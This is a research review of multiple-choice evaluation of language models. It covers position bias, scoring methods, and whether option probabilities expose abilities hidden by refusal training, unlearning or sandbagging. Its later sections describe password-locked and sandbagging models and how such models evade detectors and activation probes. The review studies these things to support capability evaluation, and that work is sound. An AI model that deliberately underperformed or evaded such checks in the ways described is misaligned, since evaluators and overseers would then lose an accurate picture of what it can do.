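Many models favour a particular option letter or position in the list, regardless of the text there. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. When asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, the model chose A in all four rotations of the options heat, light, solar and electrical, so it was right only when A was heat.

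Averaging over answer orders removes a model's preference for a particular letter. Suppose a model gives the correct text a weight of 3 and a wrong text a weight of 2, so it would choose correctly 60% of the time if it had no letter preference. Now suppose the weight of whichever text is labelled A is multiplied by 4.

| Order | Correct text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text at A (weights 3 and 8) | 27% | 73% |
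| Correct text at A (weights 12 and 2) | 86% | 14% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Average of the two logprobs, converted back and rescaled | 60% | 40% |

Averaging the probabilities gives the correct text the highest value. Averaging the logprobs also recovers the original 60%, because each text receives the bonus for A once, so the bonus cancels. With four options, this takes four rotations, so that every text appears once under every letter.

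On the radiator question, a vote over the four written answers is a tie, because the model chose A every time and A stood for a different text in each order. The option probabilities still favor the correct answer, "heat". It had 44%, 44% and 32% of the option probability in the three orders where the model was wrong, and its average over all four orders is at least 13 points higher than any other option's. An evaluator without log-probabilities could find the same lead by sampling each order repeatedly at temperature 1. *GYROval* (2026) describes reordering as the only workable correction on text-only APIs, because other methods need option probabilities. That claim seems too strong where an evaluator can afford to estimate the probabilities by sampling.

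Reordering the options only partly corrects for a model's preference for certain letters. Across 41 open models and the benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer. Combining each order with its reverse cut this to 8.2 points. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference for early letters over late ones but not for outer letters over inner ones. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing, about two in five ended up with a wrong answer.

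Current commercial models show much weaker order effects. Ok and colleagues asked three of them 535 MMLU questions and compared the effect of reordering with that of simply asking again:

| Model | Answers that differ when the same order is repeated | Answers that differ between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

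Only GPT-6 Luna showed a difference between the columns larger than chance would explain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a law school admission test, where shuffling changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed every correct MMLU answer at A, then at B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. They describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to the effect of answer position. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation for most models, but GPT-5.2's rose to 8.1 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, so low variation in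 English may not carry over to other languages.

Easy tests can also hide position bias. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba's study of four API models could detect it only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers could change with option order for the bias to show.

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,700 harder questions from graduate-level and legal tests. Reversing the order of the options raised its score by only six questions, because it gained 62 correct answers and lost 56. It also switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions. Across eight option orders, it got 11% of the questions it had initially answered correctly wrong at least once.

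Song and colleagues also tested twelve open models that select the option with the highest probability instead of writing an answer. When the order of the options stayed the same, these models gave the same answer in all eight requests for 91.9% to 100% of questions. When the order changed, they lost 23.2% to 64.2% of their initially correct answers. These models differ from GPT-6.1 Sol in size and training, so the scoring method may not be the cause of any differences in their results. But the result shows that a log-probability without sampling noise can still give a misleading answer every time.

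### Spelling and length

Adding up the probabilities of each letter's spellings, such as "A" and "a", can change which option ranks first. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many real cases of this.

The paper describes summing logits across spellings, but its example adds probabilities. The two methods can favor different answers because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. If "A" had a probability of 0.70 and "a" 0.001, while "B" had 0.15 and "b" 0.10, A would win on total probability (0.701 to 0.25) but lose on summed logits.

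Length corrections, which letter scoring does not need, matter when a study ranks different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open models by the length-adjusted log-likelihood of each answer and closed models by the text they wrote, because the closed models' probabilities were unavailable. Any gap between the two groups' scores therefore reflects both ability and scoring method.

Scoring options separately can also lower accuracy when one option refers to the others. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026), four models rated each option from 0 to 100 without being shown the others. On 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models were given the full list. Text scoring that leaves the options out of the prompt should have the same problem.

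### Knowledge that option scores reveal, invent or miss

Hu and Levy's grammar results are the best evidence here that probabilities can reveal knowledge that does not appear in a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B's ranking of the answer letters shows that the probabilities can also contain this information when the response opens with unrelated text. Neither study involved a model that was trying to conceal an ability or had learned to refuse dangerous questions in particular.

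Option scores can also overstate what a model knows. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will score 50% on average without knowing any of the answers. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found signs of this. Models often treated several options as correct to some extent, even on questions they answered correctly in every ordering of the options.

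Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the options from 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. Moving the correct option through all four positions changed the estimated scores by at most 2.2 points, so reordering does not remove clues in the wording. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes recalled relevant facts or inferred the missing question, so success without the question does not always come from superficial clues.

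Some models' scores depend more on the answer options than others'. Hanna and Feng also had models answer in their own words, then matched each reply to an option in a second step. GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score fell only from 81.8% to 81.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 5.8 points. Because the matching step used the options, it may have turned some vague replies into correct answers.

The opposite error occurs when a model needs to reason, because a first-token score taken before the reasoning misses any accuracy the reasoning adds. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason first raised its MMLU score from 81.8% to 89.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.5 points.

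*STRIVE* (2026) found a larger gap on a task that asked which of four characters best fitted a description such as "unusual but plausible". The best of several probability scores from Qwen3-30B was right about 48% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 58% when asked in words, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning scored 68%. With only 120 sentences, the ten-point gap could be partly chance, but the twenty-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. The result conflicts with Hu and Levy's, probably because the tasks differ. A sentence's probability is a good guide to whether it is grammatical, but a much weaker guide to whether it satisfies an unusual condition.

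### Multiple-choice scores and long tasks

Multiple-choice scores track some broader differences between models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 189 models on 31,554 questions and separated ability from positional preference and guessing. The ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a leaderboard based on human preferences. This supports using such tests to rank models across a wide range of ability, but it doesn't show that a model above a certain score can do a particular dangerous job.

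A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, and the model has to recognise it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that this is a different task from producing an answer, and that the multiple-choice format allows shortcuts that producing an answer does not. In a long task, the model also has to decide what to do next, use tools, notice when a step has failed and recover from it.

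Small error rates also accumulate. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step task would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. A model that checks its work could do much better, and one that builds on an early mistake could do worse. An evaluator can't tell these models apart from a score of 95% on separate questions, whether the score comes from log-probabilities or written answers.

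## Experiments on models with deliberately suppressed capabilities

To test whether option probabilities can reveal a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make one. Researchers train a capable model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Testers without the password then try to recover that score by other means.

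Most of these experiments study sandbagging. They give good reason to think that a model trained to answer badly also assigns misleading probabilities to the answer options, so scoring the options would not recover its real ability. There is less evidence about refusal training, where log-probabilities look most promising for recovering suppressed ability.

### What suppression could do to option probabilities

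Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, unlearning aims to remove the underlying knowledge, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways sandbagging could arise. A model could underperform strategically, a dishonest developer could train it to fail, or a botched attempt at unlearning could hide an ability without removing it.

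The table shows what each could do to the four options in the running example, where C is correct. The figures are invented.

| Suppression | A | B | C | D | Option score over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training that changes only the refusal words | 4% | 6% | 80% | 10% | The model's full score |
| Unlearning that removes the knowledge | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | About 25% |
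| Sandbagging by imitating a weaker model | 22% | 24% | 30% | 24% | The weaker model's score |
| Sandbagging by favouring one position | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | About 25% |
| Sandbagging by avoiding the correct answer | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% | Below 25% |

The usual training method explains why sandbagging would change the option probabilities. A model learns to imitate example answers by minimising the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the example answer to question x. If the examples come from a weaker model that gives each answer a probability w(y | x), the expected loss is

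−Σᵧ w(y | x) log p(y | x)

This is smallest when p equals w for every answer. A perfectly trained imitator would therefore assign the same option probabilities as the weaker model, and they would show no trace of the imitator's own knowledge. Real training is imperfect, so some trace may remain.

Refusal training differs because its example replies are refusals, which contain no option letters. It raises the probability of a refusal but does not train the model to rank A, B, C and D in any particular order, so it is plausible, though not certain, that the model keeps its earlier ranking.

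### Refusal-trained models

None of the experiments in this section compares option scores with written answers on a model trained to refuse dangerous questions. The closest is Wang and colleagues' result for the "moral scenarios" questions that Llama-2 7B refused, and guessing could account for much of it.

A direct test would need a refusing model and a helpful-only version of it. The evaluator would take the questions that the first model refuses, score its option probabilities, and compare the result with the helpful-only model's answers to the same questions. If the helpful-only model got 80% right and the option probabilities got 58%, scoring the options would have recovered 60% of the performance above guessing:

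(58 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 60%

The evaluator should also run the test on a model that refuses the questions and is known to lack the knowledge. Its option score should be close to 25%. A much higher score would mean that the questions contain clues to their answers.

Researchers have more often studied refusals by sampling. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small open models and used a classifier to rate how harmful each reply was. The single reply at temperature 0 usually suggested that the model was safe, but sampling showed that all three models sometimes gave harmful replies. In the paper's plotted examples, with 1,024 replies to one request, the average reply was more harmful than the temperature-0 reply. Angell and colleagues' later tests, with 10,000 samples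 per request, are consistent with these results.

These results show that a refusal at temperature 0 is poor evidence of how a model will behave over many attempts. They are weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because the classifier judged whether a reply was harmful, not whether it was correct. A model could comply with a dangerous request and get the science wrong. The experiments also needed only text, so they do not show that an evaluator would have learned more from log-probabilities.

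### Unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues' main experiments concern unlearning. One used a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. At temperature 0, the model appeared to have forgotten them, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the rate of correct answers was above 10%, though the observed rates were below these limits.

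In another experiment, the researchers trained the small model Phi-1.5 to forget facts about invented authors. They sampled 1,024 answers to one question and measured how closely the wording of each matched the correct answer. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical scores at temperature 0 but very different spreads across the samples. For two older methods, the average sampled answer was about as close to the correct answer as the temperature-0 answer was, but scores varied enough that individual samples could reveal considerably more.

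This is good evidence that collecting only one answer per question can make unlearning look more successful than it was. It does not establish that fixed-option scoring would detect the remaining knowledge, because a correct answer can appear in a few samples even when a plausible wrong answer is more likely and would score higher.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked for the remaining knowledge in the model's activations instead. The method borrows from a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. For each option, the software records the activations at the option's last token. It then uses questions that the model answers correctly to find the average difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

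direction = average of (correct option − mean of the wrong options)

On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises. The next table shows how often that option was correct, alongside the same figure for questions whose answers the model had not learned.

| Model | Correct option recognised | Result on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
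| Gemma-2-9B, trained to sandbag | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, password-locked | 93% | About 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with abilities hidden by circuit-breaking | 90% | About 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before unlearning | 85% | |
| Gemma-2-9B, after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before unlearning | 85% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after unlearning by two methods | 36% and 38% | 35% |

Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts the internal states behind unwanted output. The method could still identify the correct answers after circuit-breaking but not after unlearning. On a third model, Zephyr-7B, recognition fell from 91% to 46% with one unlearning technique and to 51% with the other, so some of the knowledge may have remained.

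Unlearning could also reduce recognition in neighbouring subjects. When Dingeto trained Gemma-2-9B to forget only computer security, recognition in that subject fell to 34%. It also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

A low result does not prove that a model has permanently lost knowledge. As Dingeto acknowledges, light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge, and the activations look the same whether a model has lost a fact or never learned it. An option score near 25% is even weaker evidence because it comes only from the model's output.

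### Models told to underperform

The simplest way to make a model sandbag is to instruct it to underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues did this in 2024 with a system prompt that told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, the model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. Taylor and colleagues add that the model underperformed specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. This shows that a model can selectively lower one kind of score, but it is not evidence that models sandbag on their own, because the model was following instructions.

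*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether such underperformance can be detected from the score. The idea comes from clinical psychology. A person who claims memory loss but scores well below 50% on a two-choice test must remember the answers to avoid them. Cacioli gave three small open models 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy across the four subjects.

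| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30–63% | 27–62% | 2–12% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26–63% | 22–60% | 3–8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26–58% | 16–42% | 11–34% |

No model scored below 10% in any subject when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored that instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions. The last column shows that they could avoid correct answers, but they did so only when the prompt explained how. There were also no false alarms, because no model fell below 10% under ordinary instructions or when the prompt said only that the test was high-stakes.

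Llama complied more often, but largely by favouring certain answer positions. It chose option E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when told to underperform.

The models answered with a single letter at temperature 0, so the letter they wrote was also their most probable one. Choosing the option with the highest log-probability would therefore have given the same low scores. Log-probabilities might still have helped with Llama, because averaging them over different option orders could cancel much of its preference for the middle positions and reveal which answer it favoured.

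Evaluators don't need log-probabilities to detect a model that consistently avoids correct answers, because its score falls below chance. If a model knows and avoids the answers to 10% of the questions in a four-option test and guesses the rest, it will score 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, that is about two standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. One model that Dingeto trained to sandbag scored 11% on four-option questions, which is far too low to be explained by guessing.

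A model that sandbagged more carefully would avoid this mistake. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up to Cacioli's work, warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers expected from a weaker one.

### Models trained to underperform

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate weaker performance on code, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the hidden performance by fine-tuning (further training) without the password. On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good example was often enough. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a multiple-choice letter carries much less information than a full solution.

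They graded the answer each model wrote at temperature 0. When a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, this is the option with the highest probability, so fixed-option scoring on MMLU would have reproduced the locked model's low score. Scoring the answer texts might still have revealed the knowledge, because the training taught the model which letters to write, not which texts to prefer.

Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, often left performance far below the level that the password unlocked. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts, restored most of the performance on code and criticism. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because there were too few correct attempts to reward. The researchers measured how much ability they could recover, but not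 how often the same methods would wrongly flag a model with no suppressed capabilities.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) combined password-locking with circuit-breaking to make hidden abilities harder to recover. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning could still recover them. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, failed on the circuit-broken models.

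Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested methods for detecting sandbagging as well as for recovering suppressed capabilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five. It had the models' weights and a small trusted model for comparison. In the first phase it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, and in the second it could also train the models. The percentages are the blue team's stated confidence that a model was sandbagging.

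| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the small trusted model | 95% | 95% |

To judge a model correctly, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagger was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was. It judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it accused all three honest models of sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. The team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the thresholds, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

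Cedar matters most for log-probabilities because the red team had trained it to match a weaker model's entire next-token distribution, not just the answers that model wrote. The training text came from school mathematics, chats and web pages, but Cedar also underperformed on tasks it had not trained on. The password raised its score from 75% to 90% on a set of reasoning problems and from 31% to 58% on the hacking challenges.

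Cedar was trained to imitate a weaker model's option probabilities, so an evaluator who compared the two models would expect their probabilities to look similar. However, the imitation was incomplete. The weaker model scored 61% on the reasoning problems, 14 points less than Cedar, so Cedar's probabilities may have contained other traces of its real ability. The blue team could have calculated every log-probability from the weights, but the researchers say they did not investigate methods based on a model's uncertainty.

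Oak illustrates a simpler limit of fixed-option scoring. Oak underperformed only on tasks where it had to use software tools to find a hidden piece of text, and the method would not have applied to those tasks because they have no list of answers.

### Output probabilities as a warning sign

Even if the highest-scoring option is wrong, the probabilities of the other options might suggest that the model is suppressing the correct answer. Dingeto tested this by training detectors to distinguish questions where the model suppressed an answer it could have given from questions it could not answer. One detector used features of the output, such as the model's confidence in its answer and that answer's lead over the alternatives. Another used the model's activations.

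The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hidden answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Hofstätter and colleagues had made the last two models.

| Model | Output features | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dingeto to sandbag | 0.645 | 0.718 | |
| Password-locked | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
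| Circuit-broken | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

For the last two models, output features worked almost as well as activations. Both models tended to give wrong answers with low confidence, which made those answers easier to spot. This is the best evidence here that output probabilities can help expose sandbagging. The detector flags suspicious answers but does not identify the correct ones.

A detector with an AUC of 0.845 can still make many mistakes. If the suspicion scores in both groups followed normal curves with the same spread, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the unknown answers would catch about 42% of the hidden ones. With an AUC of 0.892 it would catch 54%, and with 0.929 it would catch 67%.

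Output features become less useful when a model gives its wrong answers confidently, because a confident wrong answer has much the same probabilities as a confident right one. In a separate test, Dingeto told Gemma-2-9B to give deliberately wrong answers and compared them with honest ones. As the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose, the AUC of the output detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the activation detector stayed near 0.95. The test covers only one model and one form of concealment.

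An outside evaluator would also need examples already labelled as hidden or unknown to train the detector, and these are unlikely to exist for a new commercial model. Reading the output features directly requires what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, although Dingeto calls the features "black-box". Sampling the model repeatedly, with its answers restricted to the option letters, could replace some of the information these features provide.

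### Fine-tuning and activations compared

Fine-tuning has recovered more hidden ability in these experiments than any other method. In the auditing game, fine-tuning Cedar on one correct example of a task raised its performance above the level its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking challenges, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

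The 35-point gain probably overstates how much of Oak's capability had been suppressed. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%, and the model scored 56% before the red team changed it. A gain of 35 points would take Oak to about 63%, above its original score. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from better use of existing skills or from new learning.

Honest models can also improve, which causes false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving that it occurred. This distinction matters less to an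 evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model could be.

The training examples have to resemble the task. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its scores on other tasks, but training Oak on other tasks did not restore its performance on the hacking challenges. Teaching the models not to refuse harmful requests did not recover any hidden performance either, although earlier studies had some success with it. A helpful-only model could therefore still sandbag.

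Access to activations gave mixed results. Probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the red team had given Baobab and Oak. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt sandbagging. The best accuracy under noise was 9% above the starting level on tasks where a model sandbagged and 4% above it elsewhere. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

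Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found similar problems in small models trained to fail mathematics questions when told they were being audited. Activation probes flagged 99% of examples from models given harmless fine-tuning. A check based on answer probabilities flagged nothing, but the researchers ran it on MMLU questions, which the models had been trained to keep answering correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence about what log-probabilities would show on the suppressed task. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without the audit notice also did not restore the hidden performance.

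The version of Dingeto's activation method that flags hidden answers needs a copy of the same model from before the suspected change, which an outside evaluator may not have. Training can also defeat it. Dingeto trained one model to sandbag while hiding the correct answer from the activation test. The model still scored 71% when a trigger unlocked its ability, but without the trigger the test identified the correct option only 34% of the time, close to its 31% rate on unknown questions.

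## What external evaluators can run and what access they receive

External evaluators mostly use public testing software, which can only work with what an API returns. They depend on the developer for anything more. Since 2025, some developers have given selected evaluators unreleased models, raw reasoning and office space, but in most cases it is unclear whether they also provided log-probabilities.

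### What the public tools support

Biderman and colleagues describe EleutherAI's testing software, lm-evaluation-harness. According to its documentation page *API Model Backend*, tasks that depend on the likelihood of a given answer, such as MMLU, run only on completion endpoints. Completion endpoints are API addresses that accept plain text and return a continuation, while chat endpoints accept a series of messages and return a reply.

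The documentation doesn't give a reason for the limit, but the scoring method explains it. The software needs log-probabilities for the answers it submits, and OpenAI's chat interface returns them only for tokens the model generates. The interface's list of 20 likely tokens would often be enough to compare the letters A to D, but that is a different procedure and doesn't work for longer answers.

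A completion endpoint does not always provide prompt log-probabilities. OpenAI, for example, blocked them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023. Evaluation that relies on them works best when evaluators run the model on their own hardware, because they can then choose what the server returns.

The software can also wrap a prompt in a model's chat format before sending it to a completion endpoint. This puts the candidate answer where the model's reply would begin, so an evaluator can see how a safety-tuned open model ranks the answer options on questions it refuses to answer. Evaluators cannot run this test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

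Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers more models. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in connections to nine developers' APIs, several cloud services and various programs for running open models locally. Two of these programs, TransformerLens and nnterp, are research tools for reading a model's activations. An evaluator can run the same test on a commercial model and a downloaded one, but Inspect cannot supply information that an API withholds. Reasoning from OpenAI's models, for example, passes through Inspect encrypted, so the evaluator can't read it.

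Inspect has also stopped passing temperature, top_p and top_k to any Claude model, because Anthropic's API rejects these settings from version 2026-10-21 onwards. The test still runs, and Inspect logs a warning. This affects even Claude Opus 4.5, which accepted a temperature setting under earlier versions of the API.

Inspect defaults to OpenAI's newer Responses interface for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI's help page describes logit bias only for the older chat interface, so an evaluator who wants to try logit bias has to switch to that interface first.

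### Two scoring methods under one benchmark name

Researchers who compare open and closed models sometimes score the open ones by probabilities and the closed ones by their written answers, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* did. Both sets of scores then appear under the same benchmark name.

Scoring models by different methods can reverse their ranking. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' MMLU results, Llama-2 13B leads Llama-2 7B by 6.6 points on written answers and by 5.3 points on first-token probabilities. But scoring the 7B model by its written answers and the 13B model by its probabilities would put the smaller model ahead, 41.0% to 40.2%.

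In this example, mixed scoring would favour a closed model. It could also favour an open one, because a small model without instruction training may rank the options well but write its answers in a form that the grading software doesn't recognise.

The problem may be smaller for recent models. In the same study, the two methods differed by only 0.4 points for Mixtral 8x7B, the most accurate of the six models. Nobody outside the developer can make this comparison for a closed model that returns no log-probabilities. Evaluators can avoid the mismatch by grading every model on written answers. If they also report probability-based scores for the open models, readers can see how much the method matters.

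### Refusals in biological and chemical tests

The refusal rate limits how much log-probabilities could add to a benchmark score. If an evaluator counts refusals as errors, recovering the refused answers can raise the score by at most the share of questions refused. Applied to the refusal rates given earlier, this rule produces very different limits:

| Model and test | Questions refused | Largest possible increase |
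|---|---|---|
| Three of the four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, WMDP biology and chemistry | 0% | None |
| The fourth model, WMDP biology | 0.6% | 0.6 points |
| The fourth model, WMDP chemistry | 1.7% | 1.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5, medical licensing test | 17.4% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4, molecular biology test | More than 50% | More than 50 points |
| Claude Fable 5, rare-disease test | 99.4% | 99.4 points |

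On WMDP, an evaluator could have learned almost nothing new about refused questions from log-probabilities. There was much more to recover on the rare-disease test, but the replies were empty, so there was nothing to score. Log-probabilities are most promising for learned refusals on a test like Opus 4's. This limit on what they can add applies only to refusals, not to wrong answers that a model gives deliberately.

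Inspect offers another way to deal with refusals, which can distort a capability test. When the classifiers that screen requests to a Claude 5 model decline one, Inspect can have a different Claude model answer it. In the example in UK AISI's guide, Claude Opus 4.8 receives the requests that Claude Fable 5 declines. Evaluators have to turn this feature on, and a single score reported with it on would combine the results of two models. If a fallback model had answered 90% of the 222 refused medical questions correctly, the reported score would have risen from 79.7% to 95.4%, although Fable 5 had answered no additional questions.

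Evaluators can turn off Google's filters on Gemini models for five categories of content, including dangerous activities, but the model itself can still refuse to reply.

UK AISI had begun to rely less on multiple-choice questions before most of these models existed. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes tests of chemical and biological misuse that use short open-ended questions. Other language models grade the answers using expert-written marking guides. UK AISI reasons that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, but open-ended ones give a much fuller picture of what a model can do.

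The same article lists five ways to bring out a model's abilities: better prompts, settings such as temperature, fine-tuning, breaking the safeguards, and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools or repeated attempts). It does not include reading option probabilities. Breaking the safeguards deals with refusals more directly than reading probabilities does, because the evaluator gets a complete answer to grade. But if the attempt fails, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have answered. Log-probabilities might help then, if the question is multiple choice.

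### Access before release

Until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because some of the most severe risks could arise while a company is still using a model internally.

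OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Most of these require long answers or a series of actions, with no fixed options to score.

OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI says it has worked with the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, the nonprofit evaluator METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

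Early access did not always give evaluators enough time to test models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1. METR expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores.

The time available also affects which substitutes for log-probabilities are practical. UK AISI planned for its quickest automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. More thorough tests would take one to two weeks, and the most intensive ones several weeks. Restricted sampling on WMDP's biology questions, estimated earlier at two hours, would fit easily into the shortest of these periods, but unrestricted sampling, estimated at 11 days, would not.

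METR received broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, whose assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and for that purpose a raw chain of thought is probably more informative than the probability of an answer letter.

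METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report relied on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

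The following table covers four cases in which evaluators had access to models before release or to internal models.

| Evaluator | Models | Access beyond the usual replies | Length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, the US institute and Pattern Labs | OpenAI o3 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Relatively short for METR; otherwise not established |
| METR | The best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Raw reasoning and non-public information | An assessment period of four weeks |
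| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | A helpful-only variant, with content filters switched off | Not established |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pre-release checkpoints | Not established |

The last row comes from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists a July 2026 assessment of deception, scheming and sabotage. In all four cases, it is unclear whether the evaluator received log-probabilities, could fine-tune the model or could read its activations. This does not show that the developer refused such access, because evaluators usually describe the access they used and may have had permissions they did not need.

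After release, evaluators can also test the models that everyone else uses. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR has long measured such abilities by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. The tasks require the model to write and run software, so the probabilities a model assigns to answer options would add little.

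### Helpful-only models as an alternative

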